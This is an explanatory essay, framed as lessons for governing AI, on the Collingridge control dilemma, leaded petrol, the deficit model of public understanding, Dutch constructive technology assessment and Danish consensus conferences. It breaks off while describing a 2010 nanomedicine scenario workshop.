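# Constructive Technology Assessment and Upstream Public Engagement: Lessons for Governing AI

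## Why new technologies are hard to steer

Constructive technology assessment and upstream public engagement are two ways to influence a technology while people are still designing it. Dutch officials and researchers developed the first from the 1980s onward, and a group of British writers made the case for the second in 2004. Both respond to an older problem, which is that people learn what a technology does to a society mostly by using it, and once they use it widely it is expensive to change. Artificial intelligence poses the same problem, and private companies do most of the development and do it fast.

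Both methods draw on science and technology studies (STS), the social-science field that studies how people make, use and govern scientific knowledge and technologies. The field developed in opposition to determinism, which *Momentum*, an introductory text on technology studies, describes as the belief that scientific advance determines technology and technology determines how people live. STS researchers hold that social, political and cultural factors influence which technologies people build. Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980) gives a much-cited example. University of California researchers had developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was rough on the fruit and too expensive for small farms. Breeders produced firmer, blander tomatoes to suit it, and the number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.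 The university had chosen to work on this machine and could have chosen differently, though Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers. If choices like that one shape technologies, other people could in principle have a say in them, but they usually find out too late.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge gave this timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers on technology policy call this the control dilemma, or the Collingridge dilemma.

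Investment, habits, standards and dependent systems build up around a technology until changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and economists describe much the same thing as lock-in. Brian Arthur identified four sources of lock-in, which Pearson (2016) listed as scale, learning, adaptation and network effects. Larger output makes each unit cheaper, makers and users improve with practice, people expect the technology to last and plan around it, and each new user makes it more useful to the others. A technology can gain all four advantages without being better than the rivals it shuts out.

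Politics, as well as economics, makes new technologies hard to steer. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, describes policymakers who did not adapt their policies because they could not tell whether the fuels were sustainable. Meanwhile, the established sugar industry gained firm control over both biofuel production and how the fuels' benefits were presented to the public. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also blamed competition. Firms or countries racing to perfect one technology stop considering alternatives, and the race makes criticism unwelcome.

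His remedy was not better prediction. Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is unavoidable, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom a preference for small steps, adjusted as affected groups object. If decision-makers are going to be wrong, they should prefer options where being wrong is cheap. Genus and Stirling set out several of the tests he proposed:

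- A decision is corrigible if people can find its errors and put them right.
- Its control cost is the cost of applying the remedy once they have found a mistake. Where nobody can estimate that cost, the option with lower fixed costs is safer, because less money is lost if it fails.
- A technology is insensitive to error if mistakes come to light quickly and make little difference to the final payoff.

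Many small power stations do better on these tests than a few very large ones, even if the large ones generate cheaper electricity. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast high demand because running short seems the worst mistake, so they build more supply. Consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast. The planners look prudent, and decentralised or more efficient alternatives never get a fair comparison.

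The remedy is open to several objections. Flexibility usually means giving up economies of scale, and the developer who gives them up may not be the one who would have borne the consequences of a mistake. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions against powerful interests. They also see a tension between small, reversible steps and problems such as climate change that seem to require large, urgent ones.

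### Lead in petrol

Leaded petrol shows how entrenchment works in practice. Collingridge supervised a doctoral thesis on the case, McEvoy's *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), and drew on the same history in his 1980 book.

General Motors researchers discovered in December 1921 that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped petrol engines from knocking, which is uneven burning of fuel that reduces power. It went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL* that in October 1924 half a dozen workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery went violently insane and died. At a government conference in 1925, which Needleman and Gee call the "one day trial" of leaded petrol in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, many of the experts warned that the additive would damage public health. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, described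 the control dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did when he predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

Abandoning leaded petrol would have been cheap in 1925, when it had been on the market for two years and ethanol could also prevent knock. Over the following decades, carmakers designed more powerful engines with higher compression. These needed fuel with a higher octane rating (a measure of resistance to knock), which refiners supplied cheaply by adding lead. By then, removing the lead meant refining the petrol differently, using more crude oil, or redesigning the engines. McEvoy therefore treated refineries and engines as a single system. In the United States in 1968, antiknock additives accounted for about 262,000 tons of lead, a fifth of national consumption, and leaded petrol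 produced more than 90% of the lead in the air.

Knowledge of the harm grew much more slowly, partly because one man dominated the field. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist funded by the lead industry, had concluded from studies of lead workers that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. He also found levels of up to 15 in rural Mexicans who lived far from any industrial source, and took these to be natural and therefore safe. The levels of 10 to 25 in British city dwellers seemed close to this. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the natural level was nearer 0.2, which would put those city dwellers at 50 to 125 times the natural level. Collingridge used Kehoe as his example of what happens when a few experts control a research field, and Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe problem".

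Nobody could put a value on the benefits of removing lead, so in his thesis McEvoy calculated what each option, such as cutting the lead in petrol or fitting filters to exhausts, would cost per microgram reduction in the average person's blood lead. A government could then treat the cost of the cheapest option as an insurance premium and decide whether it was worth paying.

Better evidence began to appear in 1979, when Herbert Needleman started publishing his analysis of milk teeth from thousands of American children. According to Mike Sutton's history for *Chemistry World*, the more exposed children scored an average of four points lower on IQ tests, and the Lead Industries Association responded by asking Congress to drop or delay legislation. In Britain, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, a broad coalition called the Campaign for Lead-free Air started lobbying in January 1981. European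 countries phased out leaded petrol between 1998 and 2005 under an international protocol, up to eighty years after experts had warned against it at the conference.

The case of lead supports the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), identify assumptions about knowledge, timing and power underlying the dilemma. People had early knowledge of lead's dangers but lacked proof, and those who took the warnings seriously had no authority over the product. More research helps when nobody knows of a danger, but when warnings have been ignored, the remedy must include changing who takes part in the decision.

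### Forecasting as an answer

Governments first tried to learn about a technology's effects earlier. Technology assessment is the systematic study of those likely effects, meant to inform decisions about the technology. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) traces it to the 1950s, when think tanks such as RAND forecast technical trends to help corporations and government agencies plan their investments. Public concern about unintended harms was also growing then, and American analysts extended the forecasts to cover effects on society.

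Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the bill, wanted it to give policymakers "a balanced appraisal" of each technology and of their options. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw the office, congressional committees requested most of the studies, and staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups. The office published about 750 reports and papers. One of them, in 1983, reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. The office generally set out several policies instead of recommending one. Each rested on different values, so one option might suit members who wanted more government intervention and another those who preferred the market.

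The Republican majority elected in 1994 abolished Congress's Office of Technology Assessment the next year to show that it would cut Congress's own budget. Technology assessment survived the closure, and several European parliaments already had their own assessment bodies. Faith in forecasting had weakened earlier, for other reasons. The oil crisis of 1973, which very few people had foreseen, made many assessments worthless, including some that seemed to have little to do with energy. Van den Ende and colleagues also cite a forecaster who predicted in 1970 that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibre in tyres, but glass fibre never caught on. They also note that companies introduced the telephone for business, and people took it up for talking to one another. By the 1980s many assessors had stopped claiming to be objective and were choosing a few effects to study and discussing them with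 the people involved.

Looking ahead can also focus attention on the wrong risks. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives the example of "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanorobots might consume all the matter on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later said that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it, which is close to Collingridge's position. Gradual introduction works only if the early harms are visible and small enough to survive, and if someone is able to halt it. Lead did not meet the first condition, because its effects on children took decades to establish.

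### Promotion and control

Even with better forecasts, the American office would still have been limited because it advised legislators, who do not design technologies. In most countries, companies, research funders and economics ministries promote a technology, while regulators, health ministries and courts later control it and deal with its consequences. General Motors and its partners had half a century to build a market for leaded petrol before the US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, began its long dispute with the Ethyl Corporation over removing the lead.

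There are good reasons to separate promoting a technology from regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient with the industry. But separation also means that regulators see a design after its makers have committed to it, when changes are most expensive, and that the makers can treat social effects as someone else's responsibility. Traditional technology assessment fitted this arrangement. It gave governments grounds for imposing solutions to problems they had defined, and largely left developers' own decisions alone.

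### The deficit model

The public had no part in either job, and when people objected to a technology, scientists and officials tended to conclude that the objectors did not understand it. STS researchers call this the deficit model, the assumption that public opposition comes from a lack of knowledge and that information will end it. According to *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon, 2014), many of the science communication programmes of the 1980s and 1990s were based on the idea of an ignorant and hostile public.

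The best-known evidence against it comes from sheep farms. In May 1986 heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Ministers at first said there was no risk to health. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks. In July they extended it indefinitely. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and reported the results in "Misunderstood misunderstanding" (1992).

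Wynne found that the official scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which bind caesium chemically so that plants cannot take it up. The acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills left the caesium available, so the grass kept absorbing it. The scientists also did not consult the farmers, who knew a great deal about hill farming though nothing about caesium chemistry. Officials advised them to keep lambs back until the contamination fell, although the valley grass could not support the extra animals. To test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists penned sheep on fenced plots. Farmers told them that hill sheep do badly in pens and that this would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment largely for that reason.

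The farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials told them that the mix of isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. Scientists later acknowledged that about half the caesium in the area came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. By then many farmers had stopped believing officials. Wynne argued that this was sensible, because they had watched experts express certainty and turn out to be wrong. The last restrictions on Cumbrian sheep ended in 2012.

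The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without certificates. If so, the study supports consulting people with relevant experience, but gives less reason to consult a random citizen. Surveys also give the deficit model a little support. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science viewed it slightly more favourably, though the correlation varied with the technology in question. Even if knowledge causes the approval, teaching people more science would not change their opinions much.

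Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, did more to change official thinking in Britain than any academic study. Vets identified it in 1986. Ministers repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people, and 178 people in Britain have since died of the human form. Lord Phillips's official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its fear of causing alarm had shaped what it told the public, and that people then felt betrayed. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both the safety of beef and the prosperity of beef farmers until 2000, when the government gave food safety to a separate agency.

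In the same year a House of Lords committee recognised that citizens distrusted official science, and British institutions began to speak of holding a dialogue with the public rather than educating it. But the older assumption that the public was the problem persisted. Stilgoe and colleagues warn that an institution still makes this assumption if it holds a public dialogue to win trust for a course it has already chosen. They also note that most innovation happens in private companies, while most public engagement concerns universities and other public bodies.

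### Two ways of starting earlier

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) tries to change how a technology is designed by bringing more participants and considerations into the process while choices are still open. Its practitioners try to get developers, users, regulators and critics to share a view of the problem and adjust their plans to one another.

Upstream engagement is public involvement before research directions, investments and attitudes have settled. Organisers usually gather small groups of people with no special stake in a technology, let them question scientists about its purposes as well as its risks, and pass the groups' conclusions to a funder or a government.

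CTA works with designers and organised interests, some of whom can change the product themselves. Genus and Stirling criticise it for giving ordinary citizens a secondary role at best. Upstream engagement works mostly with lay citizens, who are freer to ask whether anyone needs the technology but must rely on others to act on the answer.

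## Constructive technology assessment in the Netherlands, 1984 to 2000

CTA came out of a long argument over who should assess technology in the Netherlands, and for whom. In 1975 Jan Terlouw, a progressive liberal member of parliament, proposed a Dutch counterpart to the American Office of Technology Assessment. Parliament rejected the motion, mainly because politicians still thought the social effects of technology a minor matter, as Ganzevles and van Est recount in *TA Practices in Europe* (2012). Disputes over nuclear energy, recombinant DNA and microelectronics soon made those effects harder to ignore. In 1980 an advisory group on microelectronics recommended that the country assess new technologies regularly. Its chairman, Gerhart Rathenau, was a physicist who had directed the Philips physics laboratory in Eindhoven, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *How do we determine our research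 themes?*

The government took up the recommendation in a 1984 policy memorandum. Under its plan, which Schot describes in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (2001), assessors would help people work out what they needed from a new technology and feed the answers into decisions as they went along. The usual expert studies, by contrast, often relied on complex models to predict a technology's impact. Ministers proposed to run the new assessments from the Ministry of Education and Science, but members of parliament wanted them to be independent of the government, and the Christian Democrats wanted them to be independent of parliament as well. The result was the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), a bureau of at most five people that opened in 1986 under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences.

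People disagreed about NOTA's role. Some wanted it to work for ministries or parliament, others wanted it to organise public debates, and a third group wanted it to influence the design of technology directly. One of NOTA's early projects was to develop a method for influencing design, which became CTA. The STS researchers Johan Schot and Arie Rip wrote much of the theory. NOTA also recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its money on impact studies from the outset.

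### Social choices in technical designs

The theory starts from the claim that a design contains assumptions about its future users, the rules and infrastructure around them, and who will be responsible if something goes wrong. Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* calls these assumptions scripts, a term from the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich. One of her examples was a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for use in Africa. To stop owners from damaging it, the engineers fixed the length of the wires and used non-standard plugs, which also made it hard for owners to adapt the kit to their rooms or have a local electrician repair it. The engineers saw this as a technical choice about reliability, but it also determined who could maintain the kit.

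If designers make social choices anyway, the control dilemma is a reason to bring those choices into the open early. Developers usually optimise the technology first and turn to customers and regulations afterwards. Schot wanted them to consider all three together throughout design and redesign.

Schot sorted the participants by what they do. Technology actors invest in a technology and run the development programmes. Societal actors, such as users, citizens and workers, experience its effects. Regulating actors make rules and represent some general interest. CTA often needs another participant, which he called a meta-actor, to bring the others together and manage their exchanges. NOTA was meant to be a meta-actor. A single organisation can have several of these roles.

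### Three strategies

Schot and Rip identified three general strategies in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997): technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment. Only the last requires participants to talk to one another.

In technology forcing, an authority sets a performance standard that no product on the market can meet and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. California did this in 1990, when it required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998 and 10% by 2003. The state dropped the early quotas in 1996 after the companies objected. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) found that the programme had in effect become a mandate for battery cars and had so far done little to improve their cost or performance. But in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing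 regulation* (2015), Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert found that manufacturers moved over time from opposing and delaying the rules towards developing the technology. The mandate seems to have failed in its first fifteen years but done rather better since.

Strategic niche management means sheltering a new technology from full competition, for example with subsidies or a demonstration project, so that its makers, users and regulators can learn about it together. Schot, Hoogma and Elzen proposed it in *Strategies for shifting technological systems* (1994) for electric vehicles, which they did not expect to become marketable without help. The protection is supposed to end gradually as the technology improves and people find uses for it. Schot and Geels report in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* (2008) that many demonstration projects involved too few kinds of people.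 Organisers assumed users had fixed preferences and gave them standard surveys to see whether the product matched. Failed projects had often either left out outsiders, and so learned little that was new, or left out established companies, and so lacked money and support. Schot and Geels add that the organisers were not using niche management as a guide, so the failures are not evidence that the method fails.

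A locus for alignment is a place or occasion where people with conflicting plans can adjust them to one another. Van den Ende and colleagues describe a good example, NOTA's study of car recycling from around 1990. Car designers were using new materials to make cars lighter, but these materials made recycling harder. The firms that dismantled old cars wanted to recover parts and materials and send less to landfill, but they had little contact with the designers. NOTA's researchers got the two groups talking, and changes to the design process contributed to a solution. The designers mostly lacked information, so nobody had to compel them. Conversation is unlikely to be enough when a change would cost a company a lot of money, and of the three strategies, only technology forcing obliges a developer to respond.

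### Schot's three tests

Adding participants does not by itself improve a design. Schot proposed three criteria for judging whether a process was useful: anticipation, reflexivity and social learning.

Anticipation means looking for social effects early and continuing to look, since many effects appear only once people use the product. Schot contrasts it with the "clinics" at which carmakers show drivers a new model and ask them about comfort, speed and acceleration. The companies learn only that drivers want more of all three, because they never ask what problem drivers would like to solve. In 1995 residents of Groningen defined the problem themselves in four workshops on traffic congestion. They came up with several feasible new traffic systems, but the engineers who designed the city's traffic system did not attend. In Schot's view this defeated the purpose, because the residents could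 not discuss their ideas with the people who would have to carry them out.

Anticipating a technology's effects is also of little use if its design can no longer change. Schot's example of a flexible design is a waste disposal site that its builders could alter later to reduce the risk. This gave the builders and local groups time to negotiate what a safe site would be.

Schot defined reflexivity as the ability of the people involved to treat technical and social design as one process, and to act accordingly. Reflexivity can start arguments sooner because it exposes assumptions that people disagree about. He did not consider this a fault. He worried more about attempts to calm a dispute by separating technical facts from assumptions about how people will use the technology, and by refusing to discuss alternatives that don't use it.

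Social learning is the process by which developers, users and regulators revise their views and rules as a technology develops. Schot distinguished two levels of it. In first-order learning, developers find out what users want and what the rules require, and design to suit, as when a carmaker discovers that drivers want quieter engines. In second-order learning, people question those wants and rules themselves. For example, a city's residents might start to ask why they need to own cars. Schot thought that radical changes, such as those needed for sustainability, depended on second-order learning.

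### PRISMA and the protein foods project

NOTA's largest attempt to put the theory into practice was PRISMA, a project of the late 1980s and early 1990s to help companies prevent waste and pollution. Until then, most firms had treated pollution at the end of the pipe, using equipment such as filters. PRISMA connected companies with government agencies and linked departments within each company. According to Schot, some firms began to consider the environment when designing processes and to measure their impact regularly, and business organisations came to see environmental improvement as a way to stay competitive. The ministries in charge of clean technology shifted their support from end-of-pipe equipment towards prevention.

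PRISMA did less well on the other tests. Its staff used a checklist that separated technical barriers to change from social ones, and the firms did not bring in environmental groups or customers to discuss more radical designs. The project came to focus on many small improvements that were easy to adopt. That is a reasonable result for a waste-prevention scheme, and firms may well have refused anything more ambitious. But participants who already agree on the goal and share a checklist have little reason to question how they make things.

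The Dutch government started its Sustainable Technology Programme in 1993 as a reaction against small improvements. Its planners estimated that to meet consumer demand over the next fifty years, production and consumption would have to use the environment 10 to 50 times more efficiently. At least one of the main initiators conceived the programme as CTA, with users and other affected people helping to define both needs and solutions, but most of its projects involved only technology developers. Managers needed concrete, promising technologies to attract businesses, the only source of lasting funds, and many project leaders regarded the problems as purely technical. A small separate programme studied the social and cultural side.

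The project on novel protein foods was an exception. The question was whether companies could make new foods appealing enough to replace meat and so reduce meat's burden on the environment. The participants came from food companies, including Unilever and Gist Brocades, and from universities, supermarkets, marketing organisations, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups. They met three times, using a method that SWOKA, a consumer research institute, had based on CTA. Representatives spoke for the future needs of consumers and the environment. Everyone then described how they imagined people using the new foods, and negotiated over issues such as taste and consumers' first reactions.

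The meetings showed that the developers had neglected taste and texture. The group wrote minimum standards for meat substitutes, and several of the companies and universities then set up research programmes to develop some of the options. Few cases in this literature affected research so directly. Schot credited the project with anticipation, first-order learning and some reflexivity, but he found no second-order learning. The participants were trying to reach a consensus and never discussed food values. They assumed that new products had to fit existing eating habits, and did not consider that the habits might change along with the food.

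Schot's verdict is less clear-cut than it sounds, because he also cites an evaluation that found the participants had reconsidered their own assumptions, which is close to his definition of second-order learning. The difference presumably lies in which assumptions they reconsidered, and that leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. Schot had also helped develop the approach he was evaluating. But he was surely right that the gain was fragile, since nobody arranged for consumer and environmental groups to take part in the research that followed.

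### The Rotterdam harbour

In April 1996 the Dutch cabinet announced a consultation about whether the port of Rotterdam needed to expand into the sea. The government had recently pushed through the Betuwelijn, an unpopular freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany, and people had accused it of ignoring the public. This time it set aside a year to discuss whether there was a problem before drawing up any plan. A separate organisation, VERM, ran public discussions, workshops, telephone interviews, questionnaires and expert meetings. Schot considered this CTA in practice, although nobody called it that.

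Estimates of how much new land the port needed ranged from nothing to 2,000 hectares. VERM concluded that there was general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The participating non-governmental organisations disagreed, saying that companies were wasting land they already had because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up and reusing polluted sites. VERM's final report included ideas from the public sessions, such as new ferries, passenger trains on the freight railway, underground pipelines for goods and special buses to carry cyclists to new dunes. The government decided to build. It also commissioned studies of the consequences and of whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere, and Schot believed this would not have happened without the consultation. The extension, Maasvlakte 2, opened in 2013.

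Of Schot's three cases, the harbour consultation did best on his tests. He found anticipation, reflexivity and both kinds of learning in it, because the dispute over land forced participants to examine their own views on expansion. Yet 71% of the participants who answered a survey said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. They had reason to think so, because participants had no direct part in the final decision, and many senior officials and industry representatives stayed away from the open discussions and gave their views afterwards.

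### Power and lay participation

A process can pass all three tests and still leave people without influence, because the tests concern what participants notice and learn, not who decides. Critics of CTA have concentrated on this weakness. In *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment* (2005), Genus and Coles found the approach promising but thought that its theorists had paid too little attention to what keeps a debate narrow. They argued that some limits are structural and that CTA's practitioners should address them explicitly. Other limits remain even after lay people have joined the discussion, because participants differ in how well they can argue and persuade. Genus and Coles drew on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas, who asked under what conditions the better argument could prevail, and Michel Foucault, who held that power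 affects what people accept as knowledge. In *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse* (2006), Genus recommended that CTA rest on democratic principles.

Schot had already replied in 2001 that CTA is meant to change how people design technology, so its criteria measure whether design is changing. Criteria for democratic participation mostly concern who gets to take part in making public policy. He considered the two sets complementary, and an evaluator could apply both. He also expected CTA to make design more democratic as a side effect, although its proponents had not made that a prominent goal.

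He distinguished two ideas of democracy, both taken from the political scientist Frank Laird. On a pluralist view, interest groups represent people, and a process becomes more democratic as more groups join it and learn from it. On a direct-participation view, individual lay people must take part, with equal access to resources and some influence on the final decision. The protein foods project does fairly well by the pluralist standard, because consumer and environmental groups helped set research priorities and felt better equipped to deal with biotechnology afterwards, but it fails the direct-participation standard. The harbour consultation did involve lay individuals, but it gave them little influence on the final decision.

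The reply is convincing for a case like car recycling, where the problem was that two industries were working against each other and a panel of citizens could have added little. It is weaker for the harbour, where the main question was whether to build at all, which a better design could not settle. The survey result also counts against Schot's expectation that more democracy would follow as a side effect.

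### Why NOTA turned to parliament

By the time of the harbour consultation, NOTA had largely given up on influencing designers. At first it had paid university researchers to write reports, addressed mainly to the Minister of Education and Science, and many outsiders could not tell what it was for. In 1990 its staff and board decided to address its work primarily to parliament. In 1992 an evaluation committee urged it to move further away from academic research and towards public debate and policymaking. Members of parliament were then discussing the ethics of science, and the government gave NOTA a leading part in organising public debates on the subject. NOTA became the Rathenau Institute in June 1994.

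Its staff did CTA only occasionally after that. Neither Schot nor Ganzevles and van Est suggest that the committee thought CTA had failed. The problem was more likely that CTA had no obvious client. Designers had not asked for NOTA's help, whereas parliament could say what it wanted and had a reason to defend the institute's budget.

For its public debates, NOTA borrowed the consensus conference from the Danish Board of Technology. A consensus conference is a type of mini-public, in which a small group of lay people hear evidence, deliberate and report. The Danish panels typically had around fifteen members, who spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. They then questioned experts in public, wrote up their joint conclusions and presented them to the experts, the press and politicians. The conference itself lasts four days, according to Participedia, an online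 catalogue of public participation methods. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on animals in its first biotechnology research programme.

The Dutch held their conference in 1993, on transgenic animals. The subject was already controversial in the Netherlands, where a company had produced Herman, the first transgenic bull, in 1990. Over three days, a panel of fifteen lay people questioned experts they had chosen and invited themselves, then issued a closing statement. Schot judged the event an organisational success. However, Ganzevles and van Est, who worked at the Rathenau Institute, report that its staff found such conferences too weak on their own to change decisions in politics or society. The institute therefore also tried working directly with powerful people. It moved back towards CTA in 1995 with GIDEON, a project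 on crop protection that brought the views of farming specialists, doctors and consumers together with those of policymakers and technologists.

The institute's effect on parliament is hard to measure, partly because politicians may use a report without saying so. In 2010 the institute counted 290 appearances in the press and other media, and fifteen mentions in parliamentary documents and debates. It has nevertheless lasted, and now employs about 60 people.

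### The Danish Board of Technology

The consensus conference had political support in Denmark that did not come from the method itself. Opposition parties with a majority in parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1985, after long public disputes about nuclear power and new machinery in workplaces. They wanted a body close to parliament but independent of the government, which would promote public debate as well as advise politicians. They also drew on a Danish tradition of popular education from the nineteenth century. Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (2010), argue that consensus in this setting is a political ideal rooted in Danish ideas of the people, and not just an absence of disagreement. If they are right, organisers elsewhere can copy the weekends and the lay panel and still find that politicians feel no obligation to respond.

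Even in Denmark that support did not last. In 2001 a new right-wing government put the Board on a list of bodies to close, and parliament saved it but cut its budget substantially. Danish politics was also dividing more sharply into two blocs, so parties had less use for independent assessments that might help them find common ground. They asked the Board for far fewer hearings. In November 2011 politicians negotiating an increase in the research budget abolished the Board's annual grant of about 10 million kroner (€1.4 million) to help pay for the increase.

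The Board reopened as a private foundation in June 2012 and has had to rely on commissions, research grants and donations. It moved from full to associate membership of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary assessment bodies, in 2017, according to the network's profile *Denmark*. It merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and has called itself Democracy X since 2024.

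## Scenario workshops for nanotechnology

The first Dutch experiments with CTA dealt with cars, food and a harbour, which everyone involved could picture. In the 2000s its practitioners applied it to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. Few products existed, and the field consisted mostly of research programmes and promises. Nobody could be sure who the users would be, so assessors could not simply invite them to meet the designers.

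NanoNed, a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes, set up a technology assessment programme in 2003. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Innovation and ELSA*, a history of the programme, the nanotechnologists felt they had to spend part of their funding on the social side of their work. Their acting director, David Reinhoudt, had watched what was happening in the United States, and in 2002 he asked Arie Rip to spend a million euros on the subject, saying a proposal of a few pages would be enough. Unlike NOTA, which had struggled to find designers who wanted its advice, Rip had a client from the start, but that client was also the group whose plans he was assessing.

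### Waiting games

Big promises bring money into a field, but they can also discourage companies from developing specific products. A company that hears nanotechnology will transform medicine still does not know which product doctors will want, what regulators will demand or who will pay, so it may be safer to let someone else find out. Rip and his colleagues called this a waiting game, in which each actor holds back until another moves.

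*Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems* (Te Kulve, 2014) examines a waiting game in the development of tiny carriers that would take a drug through the body and release it at the diseased tissue. The idea dates back more than a century to Paul Ehrlich's "magic bullets", and some of the carriers, such as liposomes, date from the 1960s. Forecasters expected the market to grow from $1 billion in 2010 to $136 billion in 2021, but there was little clinical evidence that the new carriers reduced side effects. Academic groups and small firms needed large pharmaceutical companies to fund further development, and the large companies wanted to see clinical results first. Senior managers from companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and Schering signed a European vision paper on nanomedicine, but no large drug company sat on the European working group for drug delivery.

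Food companies were just as hesitant about nanotechnology in packaging, as te Kulve described in *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games*. The delay did not trouble campaign groups that wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles until someone had shown them to be safe, because these groups were in effect asking companies to wait.

### Preparing the ground

A CTA analyst tries to bring the waiting parties together, and most of the work comes before they meet. The analyst starts by visiting laboratories, attending conferences and interviewing people, which Rip calls insertion. Outsiders have to earn acceptance, for example by telling scientists something useful about their own field, including things they may not want to hear. Gaining trust took effort because nanoscientists and officials tended to treat social scientists as a support service. The visits are also a mild intervention, since an analyst's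 questions can make people think about habits they had taken for granted.

Te Kulve and Rip (2011), in *Constructing Productive Engagement*, set the analyst four tasks at this stage:

- Understand how the technology is developing and which paths people are already finding it hard to leave.
- Find out how willing the actors are to look ahead and coordinate. Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with civil society groups, whereas DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on a framework for the risks of nanomaterials.
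- Choose participants for their role in the technology's development. In food packaging that means including retailers, who have great power over which products reach the market.
- Look for influences that developers may have missed. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, made no nanoparticles, but its 2004 report turned their risks from a contested issue into a legitimate concern.

Researchers call the paths in the first task emerging irreversibilities. They are the beginnings of entrenchment, and they appear when an early investment or a shared expectation makes one option easier to pursue and the others harder. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, looked for them in lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory tests onto a small device. He investigated two possible cases, polymer chips and microreactors for synthetic chemists. Such commitments are visible before a product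 is finished, so they give analysts a firmer basis than promises for reasoning about the next few years.

The analyst also needs to know how each participant looks at the technology. Enactors are pursuing the technology and see the world as helping or hindering their project. They tend to tell stories of progress, list the obstacles and dismiss opponents as irrational. Comparative selectors weigh the technology against alternatives and ask about cost and risk early. Health insurers, regulators, patients and campaign groups are usually selectors. The distinction comes from Raghu Garud and David Ahlstrom, who wrote in 1997 of insiders and outsiders. Rip changed the names because the same organisation can take either position. A drug company promotes its own drugs but selects among other firms' carriers. Greenpeace in Germany, normally a selector, became an enactor when it helped to develop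 an environmentally friendly refrigerator.

Enactors and selectors often don't deal with each other until a product is ready for approval or sale. A CTA workshop brings them together earlier and gives them specific socio-technical scenarios to argue about. These are researched stories of how a technology, its users and its regulators could develop together from present conditions. Each starts with a current problem, then follows one actor's attempt to solve it and how the others respond. Te Kulve and Rip describe nanotechnology as doubly fictional, because many of its products are still science fiction and claims about their effects on society are "social science fiction". The scenarios are meant to base speculation about social effects on how companies, funders and regulators already behave.

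### The drug delivery workshop

Te Kulve held his workshop in January 2010 with the help of two trade associations, one for pharmaceutical companies and one for biotechnology. He had read the reports, interviewed experts and attended nanomedicine conferences, and he expected difficulty recruiting participants. No large pharmaceutical company came. Companies said that nanotechnology was a low priority and they were cautious about discussing their research. No clinicians came either. Some were busy, and others doubted that nanotechnology had much to offer. The participants came from research institutes, suppliers of delivery systems, a drug development firm, a microsystems firm and a government organisation.

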